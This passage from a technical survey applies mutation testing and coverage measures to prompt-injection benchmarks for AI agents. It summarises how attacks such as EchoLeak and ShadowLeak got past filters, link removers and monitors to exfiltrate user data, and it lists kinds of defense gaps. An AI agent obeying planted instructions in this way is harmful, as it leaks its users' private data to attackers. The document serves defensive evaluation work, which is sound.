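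They also point out a statistical problem. A suite either detects a fault or doesn't, and the correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a score that varies continuously can't reach 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share p of the suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is

r_max = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p))

where z is the point on the standard normal curve that a share p of values exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the curve there. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the suites detect the fault, 0.58 when 90% do, and 0.27 when 99% do. So a correlation of 0.2 that looks weak by the usual standards could be close to the maximum.

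This matters because large random suites catch most faults nearly every time. For one fault, Closure-100, the pool held 6,068 tests, of which 23 detected it. If a researcher draws 10% of the pool at random, each of those 23 tests has a one-in-ten chance of inclusion. The chance of missing all of them is about 0.9²³, or 9%, so 91% of the suites detect the fault. Chen and colleagues give correlations for four faults:

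| Fault | Tests in the pool that detect it | Suites with 5% of the pool | Suites with 10% | Suites with 20% | Random sizes up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 1,998 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Math-6 | 152 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 23 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Lang-51 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.39 |

Almost every suite caught Chart-24, so there was almost no variation in detection to explain. Its zeros therefore don't show that mutants are irrelevant to it. Holding suite size constant strengthens the correlation for Lang-51, which only one test detects. If suite size were responsible for the correlations, holding it constant should have lowered them for all four faults.

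This seems a convincing objection to reading correlations of 0.05 to 0.20 as proof of a weak relationship. But it doesn't show that the relationship is strong, and it doesn't make the correlations for mixed sizes any more trustworthy, since size alone can produce them.

Chen and colleagues propose a different comparison. They go through the existing tests in random order, keep each one that runs new code or kills a new mutant, and compare the growing suite at every step with a random suite of the same size. On the same 231 Java faults, choosing tests by coverage or by mutants beat choosing them at random. Coverage was at least as good a guide as mutants until the suite covered everything the available tests could, and mutants were better after that. The best approach overall was to use coverage first and then switch to mutants.

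The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Papadakis and colleagues found that suites with the highest mutation scores catch more faults than others of the same size, and Chen and colleagues found that mutants are useful for choosing which tests to add. Neither group offers a way to convert a mutation score into the share of real faults a suite will catch.

### How many mutants resemble the fault

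The share of faults with a matching mutant depends on what counts as a match. In *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?*, Gay and Salahirad used a stricter definition than the earlier experiments. They called a mutant strongly coupled to a fault if exactly the same tests failed on both, and for the same reasons, such as the same error. They made 32,002 mutants based on 144 of the Java faults, changing only the lines that the programmers' fixes had changed.

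Although all of the mutants were in the right place, only 9.92% were strongly coupled to the fault. That figure includes many mutants that nobody would use, since about a fifth did not compile. Counting only the mutants that at least one test detected raises the share to 16%. About 51% of the faults (74 of 144) had at least one strongly coupled mutant, ranging from 27% in Closure, a compiler, to 60% in a mathematics library. Closure contains elaborate checks of its own data, and many mutants set off those checks instead of failing in the way the real fault did.

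The type of mutation mattered as well. Replacing a function's return value with another compatible value produced 18,679 of the 32,002 mutants, so any score based on the full set would mostly measure how well a suite detects that one kind of change. Gay and Salahirad suggest dropping the types that have rarely resembled real faults. In their data, a moderate threshold removed 81% of the mutants while keeping a varied set of types.

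### Security vulnerabilities

All these faults were ordinary bugs, but in *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants*, Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues (2023) studied 45 security vulnerabilities in Java projects. Each vulnerability had at least one test that demonstrates it. To make mutants, they hid one word or symbol of the corrected code at a time and had CodeBERT, a language model trained on program code, fill in the gap. They counted a mutant as mimicking a vulnerability if it failed exactly the same tests.

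Of 16,409 mutants, 646 (3.9%) mimicked a vulnerability, and together they mimicked 25 of the 45 vulnerabilities. One of these vulnerabilities let an attacker make a program hang by giving it a malformed image file. The programmers had fixed this by adding a check for a negative value. The mutant checked for zero instead, so the check never caught the malformed file and the program hung as before.

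Three vulnerabilities accounted for 471 of the 646 matching mutants, while 20 had none. One of those 20 let an attacker run commands on the machine and had an official severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Its fix had changed 17 functions, and none of the 586 mutants reproduced the vulnerability. Most of the vulnerabilities had only one test that exposed them, so a mutant that failed only that test would count as mimicking the vulnerability, even if the underlying flaw was different.

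A bigger limitation is that the mutants came from code that programmers had already fixed. The image reader's mutant damages a check that the fix added, so it can help a tester make sure that nobody removes the check later, but it could not have been made before the fix. The result is therefore better evidence that mutants can help prevent known vulnerabilities from returning than that they help find new ones.

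It would also be hard to pick out the useful mutants in advance. Garg and colleagues trained a model to do this. About 80% of the mutants it selected mimicked a vulnerability, but it found only about half of all the mutants that did. Garg and colleagues suggest that such mutants could help to compare fuzzers, tools that look for security flaws by feeding programs many random or altered inputs.

The four experiments on coupling used different definitions, so their percentages are not directly comparable:

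| Experiment | Real faults | What counts as a match | Faults with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | 357 | The test that exposes the fault also kills a mutant that the earlier suite missed | 73% |
| Petrović and colleagues | 1,502 | The mutant survives the tests from before the fix but not those that came with it | 69% |
| Gay and Salahirad | 144 | The same tests fail for the same reasons | 51% |
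| Garg and colleagues | 45 vulnerabilities | The same tests fail | 56% |

All four also rely on faults that someone had found, fixed and written a test for. Undiscovered faults may be harder to imitate, and they matter most to someone defending a system.

### What carries over to agent benchmarks

The evidence supports using mutants to find particular holes in a suite much more strongly than using them to predict a detection rate. A surviving mutant shows which case to add, even if few real failures look like it. But a benchmark that detects 80% of a set of deliberately broken defenses may not detect 80% of the defenses that fail in practice. The figure could change a great deal with a different choice of planted faults, as it did for the hand-planted faults in the C programs.

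A benchmark with 10,000 cases will probably reveal more broken defenses than one with 500, even if its cases are no better chosen. To find out which has the better cases, researchers could compare subsets that cost the same to run. Matching subsets by cost is better than matching them by number of cases, because what counts as one case is arbitrary, as it is with software tests. AgentDojo's total, for instance, comes from pairing user tasks with attacker goals.

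Planted faults are informative for such comparisons only when some benchmarks detect them and others miss them. Any reasonable benchmark will detect that a defense has been switched off completely, so that fault can't distinguish a good benchmark from a mediocre one, just as Chart-24 could not distinguish between suites. The results of Chen and colleagues also suggest that designers should first fill the obvious gaps in coverage, such as a surface with no cases, and only then use planted faults to look for subtler gaps.

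Incorrect algorithms were the largest group of Java faults that no mutation could imitate. Small planted faults are just as unlikely to stand in for the flaw in a defense based on a bad idea, such as the one that deletes only AgentDojo's own attack text. To learn whether a benchmark would expose such a defense, its designers could run the benchmark on defenses that attackers have already broken, as these researchers did with real bugs.

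## Scoring a benchmark by planting faults in a defense

Researchers can test a prompt-injection benchmark by damaging a defense on purpose and running the same attacks against it. They already know that the defense has become worse, so they can check whether the benchmark's results get worse too. Rewriting the attacks while keeping the defense the same tests the defense instead.

To score a benchmark this way, researchers would take a defense that does well on it and make mutants, each a copy of the defense with one deliberate fault. They would run the benchmark on the original and every mutant, then calculate the mutation score as for ordinary software, leaving out equivalent mutants.

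The suite kills a mutant if the fault shows up in the suite's results as a higher attack success rate (ASR) or lower utility. A mutant is equivalent if its fault makes no difference to any attack or user task, including those outside the suite.

The score applies to a suite and a defense together. A suite might detect most faults in a filter that reads tool outputs but few in a policy that restricts payments. Designers would need to test the suite on mutants of several defenses before they could say much about the benchmark in general.

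### Faults to plant

These eight types of fault would suit the filters and policies that developers put around an agent:

| Fault | Example | Case that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped tool | A filter doesn't check calendar entries | Planted text in a calendar entry |
| Missed surface | A filter checks tool outputs but ignores tool descriptions | Planted text in a tool description |
| Memorized text | A detector recognizes only one stock phrase | An attack with different wording |
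| Length limit | A filter reads only the beginning of each document | Planted text near the end of a long file |
| Omitted argument | A policy checks the amount of a payment but not the payee | A payment of the right amount to the attacker |
| First call only | A policy checks the first payment in a run and allows the rest | An attack that follows a legitimate payment |
| Failing open | The agent receives unchecked text when the filter times out | An attack during a timeout |
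| Overblocking | A filter deletes every sentence that contains an account number | A user task that requires an account number |

A benchmark that reports only ASR can't detect overblocking. Measuring utility can also reveal faults that seem like they should affect security. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes mutants of a policy engine, the code that decides whether an agent may make a tool call. The system has two versions of this engine, written in different programming languages, and returns an error if they disagree about which rules a call breaks. A fault that made one version too permissive would therefore tend to stop the agent from working rather than help an attacker.

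### When a mutant counts as killed

The same agent can resist an attack in one run and fall for it in the next, so a single success against a mutant may be luck. Suppose the original defense stops every attack in n cases, while the mutant lets k attacks through in the same number. If the fault made no difference, each of these successes would have been about as likely to occur in either run. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that all k would occur in the mutant's run:

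p = C(n, k) / C(2n, k)

For large n this is close to 1/2ᵏ, which is 6.25% for four successes and 3.1% for five. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore needs at least five successes if each run has 16 or more cases, and at least four if each run has 4 to 15.

The number of cases needed to get five successes depends on how often attacks succeed once they reach the fault. These figures, calculated for illustration, give the suite an 80% chance of killing the mutant:

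| Success rate of attacks that reach the fault | Cases that must reach it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 25% | 26 |
| 10% | 66 |

The attack text matters as much as the number of cases. The weakest text in the original AgentDojo experiments worked on undefended GPT-4o 3.7% of the time. At that rate, roughly 180 cases would have to reach the fault, which is more than AgentDojo has in any one of its Slack, travel or banking environments.

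Comparing totals is less sensitive if the original defense already lets some attacks through. Suppose attacks succeed in 47 of AgentDojo's 949 cases, about 5%. A mutant would then have to let through about 18 more for Fisher's test to detect a difference. Since both runs use the same cases, researchers can instead use McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where the outcomes differ. If the same 47 attacks succeed both times, five additional successes are again enough.

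A simpler rule works for a defense made of deterministic code, such as a policy that checks the payee against a list. The tester can take a harmful tool call that the mutant allowed and submit it to the original. The original will return the same result every time, so if it blocks the call, one success is enough. Whether the agent makes the harmful call can still vary from run to run.

Statistical significance may also be too lenient a standard for counting a fault as detected. Five successes in 949 cases is an attack success rate of 0.5%. A developer who accepts any rate below 1% would approve this mutant, even though the significance test counts it as detected. To find out whether developers would notice a fault, researchers should apply the threshold developers use in practice.

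### A worked example

In this invented example, a suite pairs each of 60 user tasks with each of four attacker goals, giving 240 cases. It uses one attack text and plants it only in tool outputs. The defense has a filter that deletes planted instructions from everything the agent reads, and a policy that allows payments only to payees the user has named. With the original defense in place, all 240 attacks fail and the agent completes 48 of the 60 user tasks.

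| Mutant | Cases that reach the fault | Successful attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter skips emails | 100 | 31 | killed |
| Filter skips web pages | 56 | 18 | killed |
| Filter reads only the beginning of long outputs | 32 | 10 | killed |
| Filter checks only the first tool output in a run | 72 | 23 | killed |
| Filter deletes sentences with account numbers | 0 | 0 | killed, because the agent completes only 27 tasks |
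| Filter skips calendar entries | 8 | 3 | survives |
| Filter ignores tool descriptions | 0 | 0 | survives |
| Filter recognizes only the suite's attack text | 0 | 0 | survives |
| Payment policy ignores the payee | 0 | 0 | survives |
| Filter applies two rules in the opposite order | 0 | 0 | equivalent |

The last mutant is equivalent because the filter deletes a passage if either rule matches, so the order makes no difference. The suite kills five of the other nine:

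mutation score = 5 / (10 − 1) = 56%

Four mutants survive for different reasons. The suite has too few attacks through the calendar. If about a third of such attacks succeed, it would need 19 of them to have an 80% chance of killing the calendar mutant. It has no cases with planted text in tool descriptions, so the designers would have to add some. Every case uses the same attack text, so the designers would have to add others to kill the mutant that recognizes only that text.

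The payment mutant survives because the filter removes the planted text before the agent can try to pay the attacker. The policy never has anything to block, so the suite can't show whether the policy works. The designers could add attacks that get past the filter, or switch the filter off and test the policy alone.

AgentDojo also plants its attacks in tool outputs, so it too would miss the mutant that ignores tool descriptions.

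Redundant mutants would inflate this score, as they do for ordinary software. Adding ten mutants as easy to detect as the one that skips emails would raise it to 15/19, or 79%.

### Mutants of a prompt-injection gateway

Nobody appears to have published a mutation score for a prompt-injection benchmark that runs agents through tasks. The closest work is *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026), which created mutants of one stage of a defense and used a benchmark of 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, as the test suite. The defense only filtered prompts, so there were no user tasks to complete.

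Their own group developed the defense, BARBICAN, which is a gateway between a language model and its tools. BARBICAN's early stages handle the clearer cases and send the borderline ones, 7,453 of the 25,000, to a trained classifier. The gateway blocks any input that remains unresolved.

One obvious way to plant a fault is to switch the classifier off. But someone then has to decide what happens to the inputs it would have received. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that the results differed enormously:

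| Change to the classifier | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| Switched off, inputs treated as allowed | 674 |
| Switched off, inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Switched off, gateway uses its own fallback | 12 |
| Always answers "malicious" | 12 |
| Always answers "benign" | 140 |

Most of the 674 changes come from the different treatment of the inputs, so they are weak evidence about the classifier's judgment. Replacing the classifier's answers with a constant is a better-defined fault because it changes nothing else. The researchers surveyed evaluations of 19 layered defenses. Of these evaluations, 16 measured the contribution of a defense's parts by removing or isolating them, and none substituted a constant answer.

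The two constants also showed that the classifier's answer could affect the outcome for only 152 inputs, all of them attacks. The gateway's other rules blocked the rest whatever the classifier said. Even a perfect classifier could therefore do no better on this benchmark than one that always answered "malicious".

BARBICAN had a real fault of this kind. An incorrect setting garbled the classifier's input text, so it ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt only 39% of the time, worse than guessing. Correcting the setting raised this to 86%, but the share of attacks that the whole gateway detected fell slightly, from 80.7% to 80.3%. Anyone looking only at the benchmark results would have had no reason to suspect that the classifier was broken. Another part of the defense similarly hides the fault in the worked example's payment policy.

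Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then built a second cascade out of public classifiers, where the borderline inputs were more evenly mixed. They made 200 mutants that gave random answers and 200 that shuffled the real answers among the inputs. The benchmark of 25,000 prompts killed all 400. A separate set of 2,003 prompts killed only 9 of the random mutants and 5 of the shuffled ones, which is no more than might be killed by chance at a 5% threshold.

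The researchers attribute the smaller set's low kill rate to the classifier rather than to a weak test set. The classifier was barely better than guessing on its borderline inputs, so random answers did little additional harm. The smaller set also had only 406 borderline inputs, compared with 3,541 in the full benchmark, which would make even a real difference harder to detect. Before blaming a benchmark for a surviving mutant, a designer should therefore use attacks from outside the benchmark to check that the fault makes the defense worse.

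### Mutation scores for other agent tests

Researchers have calculated mutation scores for agent tests that don't involve an attacker. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) studied ten systems in which several agents divide the work. Each system has a specification that lists the tools an agent may use, the tools it must not use, and the other agents it can hand a request to. Kahani and Bagherzadeh changed one entry at a time, using 14 types of change, and ran the tests on 1,084 mutants. This took 29,601 agent runs.

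In one airline's customer service system, the agent that answers common questions is not allowed to change seat bookings. One type of mutant removes that restriction. The agent still answers questions correctly, so ordinary tests pass. Only a test that gets this agent to try to change a seat can reveal the fault.

Three simple test suites, meant to resemble common practice, detected between 40% and 56% of the 177 mutants that let an agent make a forbidden call. A fourth suite, with a test for every agent, permission, restriction and handover, detected all 177. It was guaranteed to, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only mutants that at least one of its tests could detect. The scores therefore measure the simpler suites only against the fourth, and leave out any faults that the fourth missed.

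Each test ran three times, and a mutant counted as killed if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behavior. This reduces the effect of chance on each test but doesn't limit the error across a whole suite. Suppose an unchanged agent departs from its usual behavior in 10% of runs. The rule would wrongly flag it on 2.8% of tests, and on at least one of ten tests about 25% of the time. A larger suite would therefore kill more equivalent mutants by accident. A single comparison of total attack successes avoids this problem.

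Ordinary mutation tools also work on the harness, the conventional code around a model, including any guardrails written as code. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents, focusing on harness code whose behavior depends on the model's output. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines and killed 33.6% of the mutants. The scores ranged from 3.6% for RD-Agent, which automates data research, to 70.9% for the coding agent Kimi Code.

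Xiong and colleagues also wrote a tool that generates new tests, and checked it against 250 past bugs in the agents. Its tests detected 43 of the bugs and missed the other 83%, while tests from the best competing tool detected two. Its improvement in mutation score was only about 70% larger than the strongest competitor's. The tool did better on both measures, but the gap in mutation scores gave little indication of how large the gap in real bugs detected would be.

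A perfect score is easy to get with only a few planted faults. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) reports that 43 tests of an agent's safeguards detected all five planted faults. One fault caused 15 tests to fail, but two others caused only two each. The paper warns that five faults are too few to establish that the tests are adequate.

Surviving mutants can reveal gaps in a checker, even in small experiments. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes software that uses language models to turn written access rules into a formal policy and then checks the result. At first, its checks detected none of the mutants of one type. The developers traced this to a gap in the checker they had shipped, and fixing it raised the detection rate for that type to 100%.

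### A theorem about mutation scores for agents

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tries to use a mutation score to calculate the probability of detecting a real fault. The framework makes mutants by changing an agent's prompt, tools, model or context, for example by deleting an instruction or replacing the model with an older version. A mutant counts as killed if the test verdict changes, the pass rate changes significantly, or the distribution of the agent's outputs or actions shifts.

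The last condition is too broad for a security benchmark. A damaged filter might make an agent's answers slightly longer without letting any more attacks through. The benchmark would then get credit for detecting a fault that its attack success rate doesn't show.

Let τ be the mutation score, δ the size of the change in behavior that a real fault causes, and δ₀ the average size of the change caused by one mutation. The theorem is

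P(the suite detects the fault) ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

For example, if the mutation score is 80% and a fault is twice as large as the average mutation, the probability of detecting the fault would be at least 69%.

The proof breaks the real fault into a series of L simple mutations, where L is at least δ/δ₀. Each mutation has a probability of at most 1 − τ of escaping the suite. The suite detects the real fault if it would have detected any of these mutations, so it misses the fault only if all L escape. If the escapes are independent, the probability of this is at most (1 − τ)ᴸ, which shrinks as the fault gets larger.

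This argument assumes that every real fault is a combination of the listed mutations, and that the suite's chance of missing one part doesn't depend on whether it misses the others. The second assumption can fail badly, as it does for the suite in the worked example. Suppose an update stops the filter from checking tool descriptions. With a mutation score of 56%, the theorem gives a detection probability of almost 56% or more if the effect is large enough. The true probability is zero, because the suite has no attacks in tool descriptions. Breaking the fault into one part per tool doesn't help, since the suite would miss every part for the same reason.

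Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has tested the coupling assumption for agent mutations at scale, and lists adversarial settings among those the experiments didn't cover. The paper reports 7,605 trials but no mutation score, so it doesn't test the theorem's prediction. For a prompt-injection benchmark, the formula seems best read as describing what would happen if faults were scattered at random.

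### Writing faults that the suite will miss

Choosing faults from a list can waste a lot of effort on mutants that any suite would kill. A more direct method is to show the tests to a language model and ask it for a fault they would miss. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, tried this with five models on two collections of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem came with a few basic tests and a much larger set that the model didn't see. A mutant was a success if it passed all the basic tests but failed at least one hidden test.

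| Method | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Model doesn't see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Conventional mutation tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

These success rates are impressive because the models made only one attempt at each problem and got no feedback. A benchmark designer could use the same method, giving a model the defense's code and the full suite and asking for a plausible fault that the suite would fail to detect. Each undetected fault the model produced would point to a case missing from the suite.

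However, these mutants shouldn't count toward a mutation score. The model writes them to survive, so a low score would mostly reflect its skill at doing so. To confirm that each fault matters, the designer would also need a substitute for the hidden tests, such as attacks from another benchmark or from people trying to break the damaged defense.

Another way to avoid useless mutants is to target a particular risk. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) describe a system that plants privacy faults in Meta's apps and writes tests to catch them. It produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. In trials with the Messenger and WhatsApp teams, engineers accepted 73% of its tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy, so even targeted mutants often led to tests of something else.

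Foster and colleagues also used a language model to identify equivalent mutants. It found 47% of them, and 79% of the mutants it labeled equivalent really were. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 96% and 95%. Equivalence will probably be harder to judge for an agent's defense, because you can't tell from the code how the agent's model will react to text that gets past a damaged filter.

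### Making the faults realistic

Experiments on ordinary software found that the choice of artificial faults strongly affects how well they represent real ones. The best source of realistic faults for agent defenses is probably the record of defenses that have failed.

*EchoLeak* (2025) is a case study of one such failure, the vulnerability CVE-2025-32711 in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot collect private data and send it out without the user clicking anything. Researchers at Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025 and disclosed it that June. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed it and reported no known attacks on customers.

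The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a related vulnerability in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent search a user's inbox and send what it found to an attacker. The request came from the provider's own servers, so security software on the user's computer might never detect it. The provider fixed the problem in August 2025.

These cases suggest several faults to plant:

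| What went wrong | Fault to plant |
|---|---|
| Copilot's injection filter missed the email | A filter misses one style of instruction |
| Copilot's link remover missed one way of writing links | A link remover handles every format except one |
| Copilot trusted a Microsoft site that could pass data to outsiders | A policy approves a site without checking where it sends data |
| Monitoring on the user's computer could miss ShadowLeak | A monitor ignores requests from the provider's servers |

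EchoLeak also shows a limitation of planting one fault at a time. The attack got past three of Copilot's safeguards. A mutant with a fault in only one of them might survive because the other two would still stop the data from leaving. Designers could test each safeguard separately with the others switched off, and then plant several faults together. Ten faults give 45 pairs and 120 triples, so documented attacks are a sensible guide to which combinations to try first.

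*CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agent failures, sets five conditions for a planted fault. Two of them are that the fault corresponds to a documented type of failure and that no simple detector can find it just by recognizing how the researchers inserted it. In a damaged defense, an error message or a delay that the real fault would never cause might reveal that the fault was planted.

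Kadir (2026), in *EduPluginBench*, shows why success on planted faults needs independent confirmation. Kadir planted 1,440 faults in plugins for educational software. Adding checks based on the plugins' specifications raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points over conventional checks. But the planted faults came from the same specifications, so these checks were likely to catch them. Kadir also ran a general security scanner on 16 real vulnerabilities in Moodle, an online course platform, and it found none. The scanner was only one part of the larger set of checks, so the full set might have found some. Kadir writes that detecting the planted faults establishes "consistency with the encoded contract" and can't by itself show that the checks find real defects.

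Benchmark designers could run a fairer test by holding back some documented failures and basing their planted faults on the rest. They would then divide the benchmark into random subsets that cost the same to run. If planted faults are coupled to real ones, subsets with higher mutation scores should also be more likely to detect the held-back failures. The results would be the first direct evidence on coupling for prompt-injection benchmarks.

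The small number of well-documented failures would limit what such a test could show. Even if a benchmark detected all ten held-back failures, its true detection rate for similar failures could still be as low as 74%, at a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The ten would also have to be reasonably varied, because detecting ten versions of EchoLeak would be little evidence that the benchmark can detect attacks through an agent's memory.

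### When the defense is in the model's weights

Developers can also train a model to ignore planted instructions. The defense is then spread across the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, so no line of code handles calendar entries. Changing one weight at random would probably do nothing, and changing many would damage the model in ways that don't resemble any realistic mistake.

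If the trained model is a separate filter, researchers can override its answers without changing its weights. For instance, they could mark every calendar entry as safe, much as Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced their classifier's verdicts. This creates a precise fault with almost no effort. It doesn't work when the agent's own model is the defense, because there is no separate verdict to override.

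In that case, the most meaningful mutation is probably a change to the training. Researchers could leave out all examples with planted text in tool descriptions, or label some attacks as harmless. Developers could plausibly make either mistake, and the omitted examples suggest which cases a benchmark needs. But the model might still learn to resist attacks in tool descriptions from the remaining examples, which would make the mutant equivalent to the original defense.

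Training also varies from one run to the next, even with the same data, so researchers would have to compare several normal models with several faulty ones. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) describes a way to do this for faults in a model's internal structure. Researchers trained five pairs of models, giving both models in a pair the same random starting conditions, and tested whether the differences consistently pointed in the expected direction. With only five pairs, all five differences must point that way to reach the 5% significance level, since the probability of that happening by chance is 1/32.

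They discarded the faults that failed this test because they wanted faults with clear effects. Someone scoring a benchmark needs a separate set of attacks to decide which mutants are equivalent, because discarding every mutant the benchmark failed to detect would guarantee a score of 100%.

Using an older version of the same model as a mutant would avoid retraining. Bhardwaj proposes this mutation, and it is a realistic change. But an older model may be worse at carrying out the attacker's instructions, as the weak models in the first AgentDojo experiments were, so its ASR could fall even if it is easier to fool. Two versions also differ in many ways at once, so if the benchmark doesn't distinguish them, the designers won't know which case to add.

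## Coverage criteria for agent tasks, and experiments that change one condition

To find a missing case with mutants, the designer has to damage a defense and run the whole suite on it. Measuring coverage takes less work, but the designer first has to decide what to list.

### Dimensions and how to count them

Five dimensions seem a reasonable starting point for agent suites:

| Dimension | What the designer lists | Example |
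|---|---|---|
| Surface | Places where planted text can enter the context | A tool's description |
| Attacker's goal | Harmful outcomes the agent could bring about | A payment to the attacker |
| Tool sequence | Orders in which the agent can call its tools | Open a file, then pay |
| Specification | How much the user leaves for the agent to find out | "Pay the bill in this file" |
| Attack technique | Ways of getting the agent to comply | A false claim of authority |

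A user can specify a task at three levels. They can state every detail, leave some details in a file, or tell the agent to follow the instructions in a file. At the third level, a defense can't simply make the agent ignore instructions that come from a tool.

A suite's coverage of a dimension is the fraction of that dimension's listed values that the suite exercises. For example, Bhardwaj defines tool coverage as the fraction of available tools that the agent calls during testing, so tests that use three of ten tools score 30%. A tool gets full credit for a single trivial call. A payment tool also counts as covered once the agent has paid a user's bill, even if no attack has tried to misuse it. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) addresses this by counting the tools an agent may use separately from those it must not use, and testing the restrictions with adversarial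 requests.

An example calculation uses 4 surfaces, 35 goals, 3 levels of specification and 8 techniques. It excludes tool sequence because the agent chooses the sequence as it runs.

| What the suite must include | Minimum number of cases | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Every value | 35 | 35 goals |
| Every pair of values | 280 | 35 × 8 |
| Every set of three values | 1,120 | 35 × 8 × 4 |
| Every full combination | 3,360 | 35 × 8 × 4 × 3 |

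Each case has one goal and one technique, so covering the 280 pairs of goal and technique takes at least 280 cases. The same 280 cases can also cover all the other pairs. One way is to number the goals from 0 to 34 and the techniques from 0 to 7, then add the two numbers for each case. The remainder after dividing the sum by 4 gives the surface, and the remainder after dividing it by 3 gives the level of specification. Software testers call such a set a covering array, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that generate them.

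A larger suite can have much lower coverage. The six pairings of these four dimensions contain 593 pairs of values. A suite with one surface and one technique can cover at most 182 of them, or 31%, even if it has 949 cases.

Covering every pair is a weak criterion. According to *TestifAI* (2026), combinatorial testing assumes that most failures need only a few interacting factors. But an attacker can search for an exception, such as the one combination of three or four values that works. Pairwise coverage also leaves few cases for each weakness. In the 280-case suite, each pair of surface and technique appears in only eight or nine cases. If half the attacks that reach a mutant's fault succeed, 12 cases are needed for an 80% chance of killing the mutant.

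Some combinations of surface, technique and goal can't exist. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested the personal assistant OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet. Their 7 surfaces, 12 techniques and 5 goals have 420 combinations, but they built only the 169 they considered feasible. They used ten techniques on each of three surfaces (email, local documents and public web posts), but only one on each chat service. A coverage figure for such a suite should use the feasible combinations as its denominator. The designer should also publish the list of exclusions, because otherwise they could easily reach 100% by declaring the missing cases impossible.

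The mix of cases also determines the average ASR. With GPT-5.3-Codex as its model, OpenClaw had these results:

| Surface | Cases | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% |
| Links to code repositories | 4 | 100% |
| Local documents | 50 | 34% |
| Email | 50 | 20% |
| Public web posts | 50 | 0% |
| All cases | 169 | 27.2% |

Giving each of the five rows equal weight would raise the average from 27% to 51%. Neither figure is the true rate, because an attacker who can post in a group chat will attack that way. Zhao and colleagues traced the chat result to a design flaw in OpenClaw, which labeled messages from anyone in the group as if they came from the user.

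### What to divide by

No list of attack texts can be complete, because someone can always word a request differently. A benchmark may contain 10,000 texts, but nobody can say what share of all possible texts that is.

Ben Naim (2026), in *How to Do Prompt Injection Testing on an Agent*, argues for counting harmful actions instead. Ben Naim is an executive at ARMO, which sells security monitoring for AI agents. An agent can reach only a limited set of tools, accounts and destinations, so its owner can list the harmful actions it could take. The list for a customer support agent might have about thirty entries, such as reading a customer's record or posting to a channel. Coverage is the fraction of these actions that have been tested. The owner should start with actions that need no human approval, and update the list whenever the agent gets a new tool or wider permissions.

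ARMO has a commercial interest in this argument, since its product records the actions that go on the list, but the basic point seems right. Ben Naim reports that one family of detectors caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the agent to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of attacks phrased as ordinary requests. Adding thousands more of the open attacks to a benchmark would not test this weakness.

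But the list is finite only because each entry groups many possible actions. "Make a payment" covers every payee and amount, and a defense might handle only some of these correctly. Ben Naim partly addresses this by recommending that each entry also have a test in which the agent uses the right tool with the wrong argument.

Listing tool calls also misses harmful answers. If a user asks for a summary of an invoice, planted text could make the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500 without any unusual action. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) warns that an evaluation may try many instructions aimed at a few chosen outcomes and leave other harmful outcomes untested, including those that differ only slightly from what the user wanted.

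Ben Naim recommends one plainly worded test per action, plus the variant with a wrong argument. These tests would cover every action on the list but give weak evidence about each one, because an agent that obeys 10% of such requests would pass a single test nine times out of ten.

It makes sense to measure coverage of attack goals as the share of reachable harmful outcomes that a benchmark tests, and to list attack techniques without claiming that the list is complete. A public benchmark's designers can't know which tools a particular company's agent has, but if they publish the goals they test, the company can compare them with its own list of reachable harmful outcomes.

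### What existing benchmarks cover

In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues compared five benchmarks: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB, and the earlier BIPIA and OpenPI. They found that all five use only direct tasks, which the user's prompt specifies in full, and template attacks, which aren't tailored to the task.

This seems slightly too harsh on AgentDojo, because its bill task requires the agent to get the payee and amount from a file. But the survey's experiments show why the missing tasks matter. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI, in which the right action depends on what the agent reads, and ran eight defenses on GPT-4o-mini. Several, including Progent, nearly eliminated attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorized tool. They were much less effective against attacks that changed a payee, falsified the facts behind a decision, or corrupted a calculation. With Progent,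 which had held up against an adaptive attacker on AgentDojo, the agent also completed less than 30% of its AgentPI tasks. The tasks, goals and attack texts differ between the two benchmarks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of specification.

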